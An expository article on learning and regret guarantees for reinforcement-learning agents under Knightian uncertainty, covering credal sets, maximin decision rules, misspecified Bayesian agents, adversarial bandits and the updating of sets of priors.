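# Learning and regret guarantees for reinforcement learning under Knightian uncertainty

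## What does it mean for an agent to hold a set of probabilities?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. Theorists usually give the agent a collection of candidate models of the world. The agent may be unsure which model is right, but each one assigns one definite probability to every possible result of every action. In a smaller body of work, a model instead assigns a set of probability distributions to an action and leaves open which of them will produce the outcome. Uncertainty that an agent does not express as a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty. Researchers study what an agent can learn despite this uncertainty and how much reward it loses while learning.

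### Risk, uncertainty and two urns

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A bet on a fair die is a risk in this sense. A bet on whether a government will fall within ten years is harder to classify, because anyone can name a probability for it but has little reason to prefer 0.31 to 0.42.

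Bayesian decision theory represents a belief as a single probability distribution, called the prior before any evidence arrives, and recommends the action with the highest expected reward under it. The best-known challenge to this view is a choice between two urns that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. In the version used in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A subject prices four bets, one for each colour in each urn, that pay 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. People usually price red and black alike within an urn, but they pay less for either bet on the second urn than for either bet on the first.

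No prior produces these prices. If the agent gives probability $q$ to red from the second urn, the bet on red is worth $100q$ dollars and the bet on black is worth $100(1-q)$ dollars. These values add up to 100 dollars for every $q$, but two prices of 30 dollars add up to only 60.

Now suppose the agent holds every probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7 and values each bet using the least favourable one. For the bet on red that is 0.3, so the bet is worth 30 dollars. For the bet on black it is 0.7, which gives black a probability of 0.3, so that bet is also worth 30 dollars. For the first urn, the set contains only 0.5, so each bet is worth 50 dollars.

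Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, held that reasonable people make such choices deliberately, and that a simple decision rule describes the choices even though no probabilities fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), however, reports experiments in which the pattern turned up less often than its fame suggests. It also describes a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in which people offered a bet suspect that the other side has rigged the odds, a suspicion that a game-theoretic model with ordinary probabilities can capture. For designing a learning agent, why people choose this way matters less than the fact that an agent can consistently value both bets at 30 and needs more than one probability to do so.

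### Credal sets, lower expectations and the maximin rule

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. It is convex because it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed because it contains its boundary. One can picture it as a committee whose members each hold a full set of precise opinions, an image that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Joyce and Elga.

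Take any quantity $f$ that depends on the unknown state of the world, such as the payoff of a bet. Its lower expectation under a credal set $\kappa$ is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it:

$$\underline{E}_\kappa[f] = \min_{\mu \in \kappa} E_\mu[f].$$

The upper expectation is the largest expected payoff under any distribution in $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ contains one distribution, the lower and upper expectations are equal and the theory reduces to the Bayesian one. If $\kappa$ contains every distribution, the agent knows nothing, and the lower expectation is the worst possible payoff.

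Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the subject its usual name, interpreted the lower expectation of a bet as the price below which the agent will buy it. The upper expectation is the price above which the agent will sell it. For a bet on the second urn, these prices are 30 and 70 dollars, and at prices in between the agent prefers neither to buy nor to sell.

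The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations and can be much greater, whereas ordinary expectations add exactly. For example, the agent values a bet on red and a bet on black at 30 dollars each, but values the two together at 100 dollars because the pair pays that amount for certain. The separate values add up to less because the distribution that is worst for one bet is not the worst for the other.

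An agent can specify a credal set through constraints instead of listing its members. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) starts from the agent's lower expectations for a few bets. Each assessment is a linear inequality on the unknown distribution, and the credal set consists of all the distributions that satisfy every inequality. If there are finitely many states and assessments, the agent can compute the lower expectation of any other bet by linear programming.

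The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the action with the highest lower expectation of reward. If $r(a,b)$ is the reward of action $a$ in state $b$, the rule reads

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \min_{\mu \in \kappa}\ E_{b \sim \mu}[r(a,b)].$$

Its classical source in economics is a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who called the credal set a "non-unique prior".

Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't change a maximin agent's decisions. An expected value is linear in the distribution, so the expected value under a mixture of two distributions lies between the values under each. Adding mixtures to a set therefore never lowers the worst-case expected value, and neither does adding limit points. As Kosoy notes, any set of distributions and its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set containing it) give the same worst case for every action, so the agent can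 use the hull instead. This argument applies only to maximin, and some of the other decision rules do distinguish a set from its hull.

Randomising, however, can raise the agent's lower expectation. Suppose the agent may take one free ticket on the second urn, red or black. Either ticket has a lower expectation of 30 dollars. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, and the lower expectation rises to 50 dollars. A Bayesian never gains in this way, because the expected reward of a random choice is an average of the expected rewards of its possible actions, and so cannot exceed the largest of them. If someone could fill the urn after seeing how the coin fell, the agent's lower expectation would return to 30 dollars.

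### Other rules for choosing

Maximin is one of several ways to turn a credal set into a decision. Troffaes compares the main ones using an example with six possible decisions and a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The expectations below follow from his payoffs.

| Decision | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
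| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Maximin picks decision 5, the safe one. Maximality rejects a decision only if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set, so it keeps 1, 2, 3 and 5. E-admissibility keeps the decisions that are best under at least one distribution in the set, which are 1, 2 and 3. The Hurwicz rule ranks decisions by a weighted average of the lower and upper expectation, and with equal weights it picks 3. Minimax regret picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss from not having chosen another, which is again decision 5, with a worst loss of 0.53. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) takes this rule as its starting point.

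Maximin's choice of decision 5 is awkward. Decision 5 is not best under any probability of heads, and Troffaes points out that choosing decision 2 with probability 0.2 and decision 3 with probability 0.8 beats it, with an expected payoff of 2.40 on either heads or tails. This objection no longer applies if the agent may randomise, because maximin then picks that mixture.

Other objections to maximin remain. It usually returns one decision even when the agent knows nothing, whereas maximality and E-admissibility respond to ignorance by keeping more options open. Maximin can also forgo a sure gain when choices come in sequence. In an example that the philosopher Adam Elga used against imprecise probabilities, an agent knows nothing about the bias of a coin and is offered two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. A maximin agent that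 judges each bet by itself refuses both, because each has a lower expectation of −10, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. The agent would accept both if it applied maximin to the whole plan instead of to one bet at a time.

Most learning results for credal sets nevertheless use maximin. It gives the agent a value to aim for, and that value is guaranteed whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

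### Agents, environments and regret

In each round of interaction, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A policy maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to a probability distribution over actions if the policy is random. Elga's example is a reason to apply maximin to policies, since a policy is a plan for the whole interaction.

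The simplest setting is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent chooses among the same actions, called arms, on every round. In the standard stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. To collect a high total reward, the agent must try the arms often enough to find a good one without using too many rounds on bad ones.

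Regret measures the waste. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T \cdot \max_{a} E[r \mid a] \;-\; E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

the expected reward of someone who knows the best arm from the start, minus the expected reward of the agent. If two arms pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average and the agent pulls the worse one 200 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 20. An agent learns, in the sense that matters here, if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, for then the average loss per round shrinks to zero. In the stochastic bandit with $A$ arms, Kosoy recalls, the best possible worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{AT}$.

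Unlike in a bandit, actions in a Markov decision process (MDP) can have lasting effects, because they influence a state that the agent observes. For a shopkeeper, the state might be the stock on the shelf, and today's order changes tomorrow's stock. The transition law gives a probability distribution over next states that depends only on the current state and action. A robust MDP replaces each such distribution with a set of distributions. Many results assume that the interaction is split into episodes of a fixed number of steps, after which the state resets. This assumption is very convenient because a mistake can then reduce rewards only for the rest of that episode.

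Guarantees of low regret usually require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. With ordinary models, one of them must give exactly the right probabilities. A set-valued model assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The model counts as true if the actual distribution is always in those sets, however it varies within them.

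One of Kosoy's examples illustrates such a model. Every month a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient who has three possible symptoms. Studies have established how the chances of two symptoms depend on the doses, except for a few unknown numbers specific to the patient. For one of these two symptoms, the chance also depends on which other symptoms are present. The third symptom depends on the patient's history in a complicated way that nobody understands. Each hypothesis specifies the patient's numbers but doesn't specify how the third symptom behaves. The doctor can hope to learn the numbers from experience, but the model has no fixed law for the third symptom that the doctor could learn.

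The same division applies to the urns. If the second urn's contents stayed fixed and someone repeatedly drew balls with replacement, the agent could estimate the share of red and would soon hold a sharp probability, as a Bayesian does. The uncertainty stays Knightian if someone may refill the urn before each draw with anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls. If the agent didn't know those limits at first, it might still learn them.

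### Nature as an opponent

The maximin rule can be written as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses an action, and a second player, conventionally called nature, then chooses the distribution from the credal set that minimizes the agent's expected reward. This minimum is the action's lower expectation.

Because of this match, the minimax theorem applies. It states that in a finite game with random choices on both sides, the agent can guarantee the same expected reward whether it commits to its random strategy first or replies to nature's. Game theorists call this amount the value of the game. For the free ticket on the second urn, the value is 50 dollars. The agent can guarantee this amount by tossing a fair coin to choose its ticket. Nature can keep the agent from expecting more by filling the urn half and half, since both tickets then win with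 probability one half.

A randomising maximin agent therefore always acts as a Bayesian could have acted with nature's worst choice as its prior. But this prior changes with the problem. It is 0.5 for the free ticket, 0.3 for pricing the bet on red and 0.7 for pricing the bet on black. For the six decisions on the coin, it is a 0.4 chance of heads, where decisions 2 and 3 are equally good. A single prior can replace the credal set in any one of these choices, but not across all the choices the agent might face.

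When the agent must also learn which set-valued model is true, the value of the game replaces the best arm's average reward as the benchmark used in an ordinary bandit. The agent's shortfall from this value is the maximin regret.

The two theories share only their mathematics. Kosoy observes that the opponent in a real game is an actual agent or algorithm, whereas the opponent of an agent with a credal set represents that agent's aversion to the uncertainty it cannot quantify. In the example of the patient, nobody is working against the doctor. The third symptom may well turn out mild, in which case the treatment goes better than the guarantee. However, a maximin agent will not necessarily exploit such luck. If the second urn happens to hold 70 red balls on every draw, the agent that tosses a coin still wins 50 dollars on average, whereas always betting on red would win 70.

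## Why do standard regret guarantees fail when the true environment is outside the model class?

### What the classical bounds assume

The best-known algorithm for the stochastic bandit is Upper Confidence Bound (UCB). It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls that arm more often, and the agent always pulls the arm with the highest score. In the version that Kosoy analyses, the bonus after $n$ pulls is $2\sqrt{\ln T/n}$. An arm can have a high score because it is good or because the agent knows little about it, so each pull brings either reward or information.

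With high probability, every arm's average stays within its bonus of the truth. An arm whose true average is $\Delta$ below the best can then come out on top only while twice its bonus is at least $\Delta$, which allows at most $16\ln T/\Delta^2$ pulls. Each of those pulls costs $\Delta$. For rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap $g$ between the best arm and the next best, this reasoning leads to the bound

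$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \frac{16A\ln T}{g} + 3A.$$

The bound is weak when the gap is tiny. A second bound, $8\sqrt{AT\ln T}+3A$, holds for any gap. A slightly different algorithm removes the logarithm and achieves the best possible order, $\sqrt{AT}$.

Both bounds grow with the number of arms, so they are useless if the agent chooses from a continuous range, such as drug doses. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of $D$ numbers called features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. All arms share these weights, so pulling one gives information about others. An algorithm by Dani, Hayes and Kakade keeps an ellipsoid of plausible weights and pulls the arm that looks best under the most favourable weights inside it. Its regret is at most $D\sqrt{3072\,T(\ln T)^3}+2$, and they also proved a lower bound of order $D\sqrt{T}$. If the best arm's expected reward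 exceeds that of every other extreme point of the arm set by at least $g$, the regret is at most of order $D^2(\ln T)^3/g$.

The linear theorem requires only the mean reward to be linear in the features. The rest of the reward distribution may change arbitrarily from round to round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) therefore rewrites the linear bandit as a problem with set-valued models, in which each hypothesis allows every reward distribution with the mean it specifies.

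The third classical setting is the tabular episodic MDP, where the agent can keep a separate record for every state and action. Suppose there are $A$ actions and $S$ states, with states counted separately for each step of the episode, and an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) states that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and powers of the episode length. The matching regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, since an average loss of $\sqrt{SA/T}$ per episode falls to $\varepsilon$ after $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

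Each of these results assumes that the reward distribution of each arm, the weights on the features, or the transition law stays fixed. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that such assumptions are often unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact Markov description of the world would need astronomically many states, and using it would take far more computing power than the agent has.

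### A Bayesian that settles on the wrong model

An agent chooses between two arms each round. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent believes the probability of a 1 is either 0.1 or 0.6. The true probability is 0.32, so the safe arm is better by 0.18 per round on average.

If the agent puts probability $p$ on the hypothesis 0.6, it expects $0.1+0.5p$ from the risky arm and prefers that arm when $p$ is above 0.8. Let it start at $p=0.9$, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each payment multiplies the odds by 6, because 0.6 is six times 0.1. Each failure multiplies them by 4/9, the ratio of 0.4 to 0.9. The average change in the logarithm of the odds per pull is therefore

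$$0.32\ln 6 + 0.68\ln\tfrac{4}{9} \approx 0.022.$$

This is positive, so in the long run the evidence favours 0.6.

Early failures usually move the agent to the safe arm. Two failures at the start bring the odds down to 16 to 9, and an agent that maximises each round's expected reward then switches. It never switches back, because the safe arm provides no evidence about the risky one. But the log odds follow a random walk with an upward drift, so there is a positive probability that they never fall low enough for the agent to switch. Here that probability is a few per cent, and it rises to about 16 per cent if the agent starts with odds of 999 to 1. In those runs the agent pulls the risky arm forever and loses 0.18 a round on average. Over a million rounds it loses 180,000, whereas the gap bound for UCB on the same two arms is about 2,460.

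More data doesn't help, which follows from Robert Berk's 1966 theorem on misspecified models. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, and under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That divergence is the average log-likelihood per observation that a hypothesis loses compared with the true distribution. It is about 0.160 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.182 for the hypothesis 0.1, so the posterior concentrates on 0.6, even though 0.1 is closer to the true value of 0.32 and would have led to the right choice of arm. This happens because the posterior ranks hypotheses by how well they predict, regardless of reward.

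### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can fairly answer that nobody should use such a prior. A uniform prior over all chances between 0 and 1 would include the true chance, and the estimate of an agent that pulled the risky arm indefinitely would approach 0.32. The Bayesian can also check the model against the data. After 1,000 pulls the risky arm will have paid about 320 times, while the expected number under the hypothesis 0.6 is 600, with a standard deviation of about 15. A competent statistician would then reject both hypotheses. A wrong model also isn't always harmful. In this example the evidence favours the wrong arm only if the true chance lies between about 0.312 and 0.5.

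These are good answers to the example, but they make it harder to prove a theorem about an agent that runs unattended. If the agent replaces its model whenever a check fails, its guarantee must also cover the replacement rule, which Bayes' theorem does not supply. The alternative is to start with a prior so broad that the check never fails. The extreme case is a universal prior, which gives some weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate, with less weight for those that need longer programs.

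Such a prior does guarantee good prediction. If the true environment has prior weight $w$, the agent's mixture gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability. The mixture's total log-likelihood is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ below the true environment's, or about 14 for a weight of one in a million. This limits how many badly wrong predictions the agent can make about the results of the actions it takes.

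An agent that predicts well can still act badly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall that in very general classes of environments a Bayes-optimal agent may not approach optimal behaviour even in the long run. One reason is that the agent may believe exploring is too dangerous. If its prior puts enough weight on the hypothesis that an untried action ends all future reward, the agent will never try that action and so never learn that the hypothesis is false.

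A Thompson sampling agent explores more by drawing one hypothesis at random from its posterior, following the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then drawing again. If the hypothesis class is countable and contains the true environment, the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal policy tends to zero. But this shortfall compares the two policies only from the history the agent has already reached, so it leaves out any permanent damage it did earlier. The result also gives no rate comparable to $\sqrt{T}$.

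Set-valued models also need a realizability assumption. A credal set that allows the risky arm any chance from 0.2 to 0.4 contains the truth here, but it would be just as wrong as the two-point prior if the true chance were 0.45. The advantage of set-valued models is that a hypothesis can be true without describing the environment completely, which matters most when no complete hypothesis is available.

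### Agents that model each other

An environment that includes other learners is the clearest example of one that is hard to include in a prior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth". In the simplest case, this means that each player assigns positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

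Wyeth and colleagues retell a small example in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set date or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The example works because some strategy in the class is a best reply to whatever a player believes about the opponent's date.

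In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player predicts the other's next move and plays the best reply to it. If both predictions were always right, both players would win every round, which is impossible. So at least one player faces a strategy that it cannot learn to predict. John Nachbar's theorems extend this point to a wide range of games. In these games, no class of strategies can at once let the players learn to predict each other, contain a nearly best reply for each of them, remain closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions, and include a deterministic stand-in for every random strategy.

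Wyeth and colleagues drop the deterministic stand-ins and let strategies consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers whether a program will produce a given output with probability above some threshold. The program may itself consult the oracle. If its probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents the contradiction that would arise if a program queried the oracle about its own output and then produced the opposite. The class of strategies computable with the oracle includes all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal replies to suitable priors over the class.

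This solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem, but it requires all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify when the players are people. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, but there is no known limit on how long it will take to reach a given accuracy. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the search for a general and natural class an open problem.

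### Adding the model's error to the bound

Another remedy keeps the imperfect class and adds the error to the bound. If the class can approximate the true rewards to within $\varepsilon$, a typical guarantee has the form

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le R(T) + c\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $R(T)$ is the regret bound for a correct model and $c$ depends on the problem. With $c=1$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 10,000 over a million rounds, ten times $\sqrt{T}$. A bound of this kind is useful only when the error is very small. In the two-arm example the nearest hypothesis is off by 0.22, so the bound would permit the agent to lose 0.18 a round forever.

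Appel and Kosoy point out two further limits. Most such results concern methods that estimate the value of actions directly, without modeling the environment. The results also typically require the approximation to be good in every state, but realistic approximations tend to become inaccurate outside some region. A model of a car may be excellent on dry roads, but its error on ice would set $\varepsilon$ for the whole bound.

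Collecting more data cannot remove the extra term in general. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves this for learning a reward function from a fixed dataset of $N$ groups of examples. For every learner there is a true reward function that forces regret of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{N}}$$

with a probability that stays above some positive constant. Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of candidate reward functions, $\varepsilon$ is its approximation error, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the rewards, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the choices of a good policy. The second part vanishes as $N$ grows but the first does not, even though the learner may output any policy it likes.

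### Competing with a class of policies

In agnostic learning, the learner tries to do almost as well as the best hypothesis in a given class, without assuming that any of them is true or even nearly true. This works well in supervised learning. A class of yes-or-no predictors is agnostically learnable exactly when its VC dimension, a measure of its richness, is finite. Choosing the predictor with the fewest errors on the data is then close to optimal.

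Misspecification weakens guarantees more when data arrive one item at a time. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies prediction when an adversary may perturb the inputs. If some predictor in the class is always right, the learner makes at most a fixed number $L$ of mistakes, however long it runs. Without that assumption, the learner can keep its regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt{TL\log T}$, and no learner can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{TL}$. For $L=10$ and a million rounds, the guarantee goes from at most ten mistakes to a regret in the thousands.

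In reinforcement learning the comparison class is a set $\Pi$ of policies, and the learner must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in $\Pi$. Li presents a "no free lunch" result, by which some policy classes require a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ SA\}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. Simple methods nearly achieve each of the three terms. The learner can try every policy in turn, which costs $|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$, or use a tabular algorithm, which costs $SA/\varepsilon^2$. It can also act at random and score each policy on the episodes in which the random actions happen to agree with it. With two actions and 50 steps, only about one episode in $10^{15}$ will agree with a given policy throughout.

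Some policy classes are much easier than this worst case. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduced the spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at a single step of a deterministic MDP. If the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, the spanning capacity determines how many samples it needs, up to factors of $\log|\Pi|$ and powers of $H$. Without such a simulator, the number of episodes needed for some classes grows faster than any power of the spanning capacity.

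Li's results on imitation learning show how strongly the number of samples needed can depend on realizability, even when the learner can ask an expert how good any action is in any state. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, the number of samples grows only with $\log|\Pi|$ and with powers of $A$ and $H$. If it does not, the learner may need a number at least proportional to the spanning capacity, which can be exponential in $H$.

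Agnostic reinforcement learning drops the assumption that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy for the MDP, but it still assumes that a single fixed MDP generates all the episodes. The theory therefore doesn't cover environments whose dynamics drift or that contain other agents who adapt.

### Letting the environment do anything

Adversarial bandits drop the assumption that rewards follow a fixed law, so the rewards in each round may depend on everything that has happened before. A deterministic algorithm such as UCB then fails badly. With two arms, the environment can give a reward of 0 on the arm that UCB is about to pull and 1 on the other. UCB earns nothing over $T$ rounds, while always pulling the better arm would have earned at least $T/2$.

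The standard remedy is a randomised algorithm called Exp3. After each round it estimates the loss of every arm, where the loss is 1 minus the reward and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The estimate for the arm it pulled is the observed loss divided by the probability with which it chose that arm, and the estimate for every other arm is zero. An arm chosen one time in ten has its loss multiplied by ten on those occasions, so the estimates are right on average. The algorithm then chooses each arm with probability proportional to

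$$\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{s<t}\hat\ell_s(a)\Big),$$

where $\hat\ell_s(a)$ is the estimated loss of arm $a$ in round $s$ and $\eta$ controls the speed of learning. With a suitable $\eta$ its regret against the best fixed arm is of order $\sqrt{AT\ln A}$. As Kosoy notes, the best achievable order is $\sqrt{AT}$, the same as for a stochastic bandit.

This guarantee would protect the agent in the two-arm example, whatever the risky arm did. But its dependence on $A$ is a serious limit. Kosoy and Pathak observe that regret growing with the square root of the class's size is hopeless for a large finite class, and that impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite classes. Adversarial linear bandits allow infinitely many arms, but the reward must be a linear function of the arm in every round. The doctor with three symptoms cannot assume this, because the unexplained third symptom need not be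 linear in the doses.

The benchmark is also weaker than it looks when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Its regret is zero because defecting was the best fixed action against the moves the opponent actually made. But the agent would have earned 3 in every round if it had always cooperated.

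In an adversarial MDP, the environment may change between episodes. If only the rewards change, regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is still possible for a finite number of states and actions. Appel and Kosoy report that if an adversary can also choose the transitions, regret against the best policy in hindsight can be exponential in the length of an episode.

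## How is a set of beliefs updated, and how does an agent plan with one?

Exp3 protects an agent from an environment that may do anything, but it doesn't model the environment. A credal set lets the agent assume something about the environment without assuming a complete probability law. To use a credal set over many rounds, the agent needs a rule for updating it on new evidence and a way to plan with it.

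### Updating every distribution in the set

The most direct way to update a set of beliefs is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keep all the results. Economists call this prior-by-prior updating.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is the standard example. Suppose a treatment succeeds with a fixed but unknown chance. A common kind of Bayesian prior for such a chance works like a stock of $s$ imaginary past trials, of which a fraction $t$ succeeded. After $k$ successes in $n$ real trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

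$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

A Bayesian has to choose a single $t$, whereas Walley's agent fixes $s$ and keeps every $t$ between 0 and 1. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) describes this set of priors for any finite number of outcomes. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the probability of success lies between $k/(n+s)$ and $(k+s)/(n+s)$. With $s=2$ and 7 successes in 10 trials, the bounds are 7/12 and 9/12, about 0.58 and 0.75. Before the first trial they are 0 and 1, so the agent starts with no opinion about its result.

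The width of the interval is $s/(n+s)$, which for $s = 2$ falls to about 0.002 after 1,000 trials. A larger $s$ makes the agent slower to commit. Walley suggested a value of at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) shows that the same idea works for numerical outcomes with an unknown distribution. The agent finds the lower expectation of a bounded payoff by averaging its real observations together with $s$ imaginary ones that each have the lowest possible payoff.

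Fixing $s$ matters because an agent that started from complete ignorance, in the sense of keeping every possible prior, could not learn. Its set would include one prior that puts all its probability on a chance of 0.01 and another that puts it all on 0.99. A mixture of successes and failures is possible under both, so Bayes' rule would leave both unchanged.

### When the interval closes

In 2002, Massimo Marinacci studied how an agent with many priors learns by drawing balls with replacement from an urn with fixed contents. Under suitable conditions, the agent's ambiguity fades as the draws accumulate. If there are finitely many possible urns, it is enough that every prior in the set gives the true urn at least some fixed positive probability.

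Suppose the urn holds either 30 or 70 red balls out of 100, and the agent's priors for the 70-red urn range from 0.01 to 0.99. Each red ball multiplies the odds of that urn by 7/3, and each black ball divides them by 7/3. After 35 red and 15 black balls, the odds have grown by a factor of about 23 million, so even a prior of 0.01 becomes a posterior above 0.99999. The posteriors nearly agree because the evidence multiplies the odds under every prior by the same large factor.

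The interval need not shrink to a point if someone can refill the urn before each draw. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) describes an "ambiguous random walk" with this property. At each step a number goes up or down by 1, and the agent allows the probability of an upward step to be anywhere between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. For $\kappa=0.4$, the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent uses the same interval after every history, so nothing it observes narrows its belief about the next step.

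In a 2007 paper, Epstein and Schneider combined the two cases. Their agent learns a fixed parameter, but each observation also depends on something that may differ every time. For example, an urn could hold 60 balls that keep their colours and 40 that someone repaints before each draw. Even if the agent knew the colours of the 60, its probability interval for drawing a given colour next would still be 0.4 wide.

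To learn the fixed part, their agent discards theories that make the data much less likely than the best-fitting theory does. Heyen (2014) objects that this can make an agent prefer an ambiguous bet to a risky one, which contradicts the ambiguity aversion the model was meant to capture. For example, if the test is very strict, only theories with a chance of success very close to 0.7 survive after 7 successes in 10 trials, so the agent values a 100-dollar bet on success at nearly 70 dollars. If the agent instead knew that someone had drawn the chance uniformly between 0 and 1, it would value the bet at 8/12 of 100, or about 67 dollars. The values differ because the test removes the pessimistic theories entirely, whereas a Bayesian would only have reduced their weight. Heyen proposes two changes to the rule, either of which avoids the anomaly.

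### Evidence that makes beliefs vaguer, or leaves them alone

Prior-by-prior updating can also widen an interval. Take a fair coin and a ball from an urn with between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. Someone tosses the coin and draws the ball independently, then tells the agent whether the two "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If the chance of red is $p$, the chance of a match is one half, and the chance of heads given a match is

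$$\frac{p/2}{1/2}=p.$$

The agent began with a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads and now has an interval from 0.3 to 0.7. If the announcement is "no match", the chance of heads is $1-p$, which gives the same interval. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

The arithmetic is correct, because the announcement ties the coin to a ball about which the agent knows little. But the result makes free information look harmful. Suppose a maximin agent has a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads and can exchange it for 40 dollars. Before the announcement, the agent keeps the ticket, which is worth 50 dollars. Whatever the announcement is, the ticket's lower expectation then falls to 30 dollars, so the agent takes the 40 dollars.

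Imperfect observations cause a different problem for priors like Walley's, which are called near-ignorant because their bounds start at 0 and 1 but can still narrow with data. Suppose a doctor wants to know how common an illness is, but sees only the results of a test that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. Near-ignorant priors include some that put almost all their weight on nearly everyone being ill. If the doctor could observe the illness directly, a single healthy patient would rule out a rate of exactly 100 per cent and shift the weight of those priors away from it. With the imperfect test, every negative result could be an error. However many results come in, some priors in the set are extreme enough that they still make it almost certain that the next patient is ill, and others make it almost certain that the next patient is healthy, so the bounds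 stay at 0 and 1.

Piatti and co-authors prove a general result of this kind in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009). They argue that variables we can observe only indirectly are by far the most common case in practice, and regard the result as strong evidence against using near-ignorant priors in real statistical problems. The doctor can learn if the set excludes extreme values of $t$, for example by keeping only those between 0.01 and 0.99, but this requires some opinion about the illness before any data arrive.

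### A plan that the agent later wants to abandon

Exchanging the ticket for 40 dollars is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, even though it has learned nothing unexpected. The problem also arises in a three-colour version of Ellsberg's urn, which does not have the odd coupling of a coin and a ball found in the dilation example.

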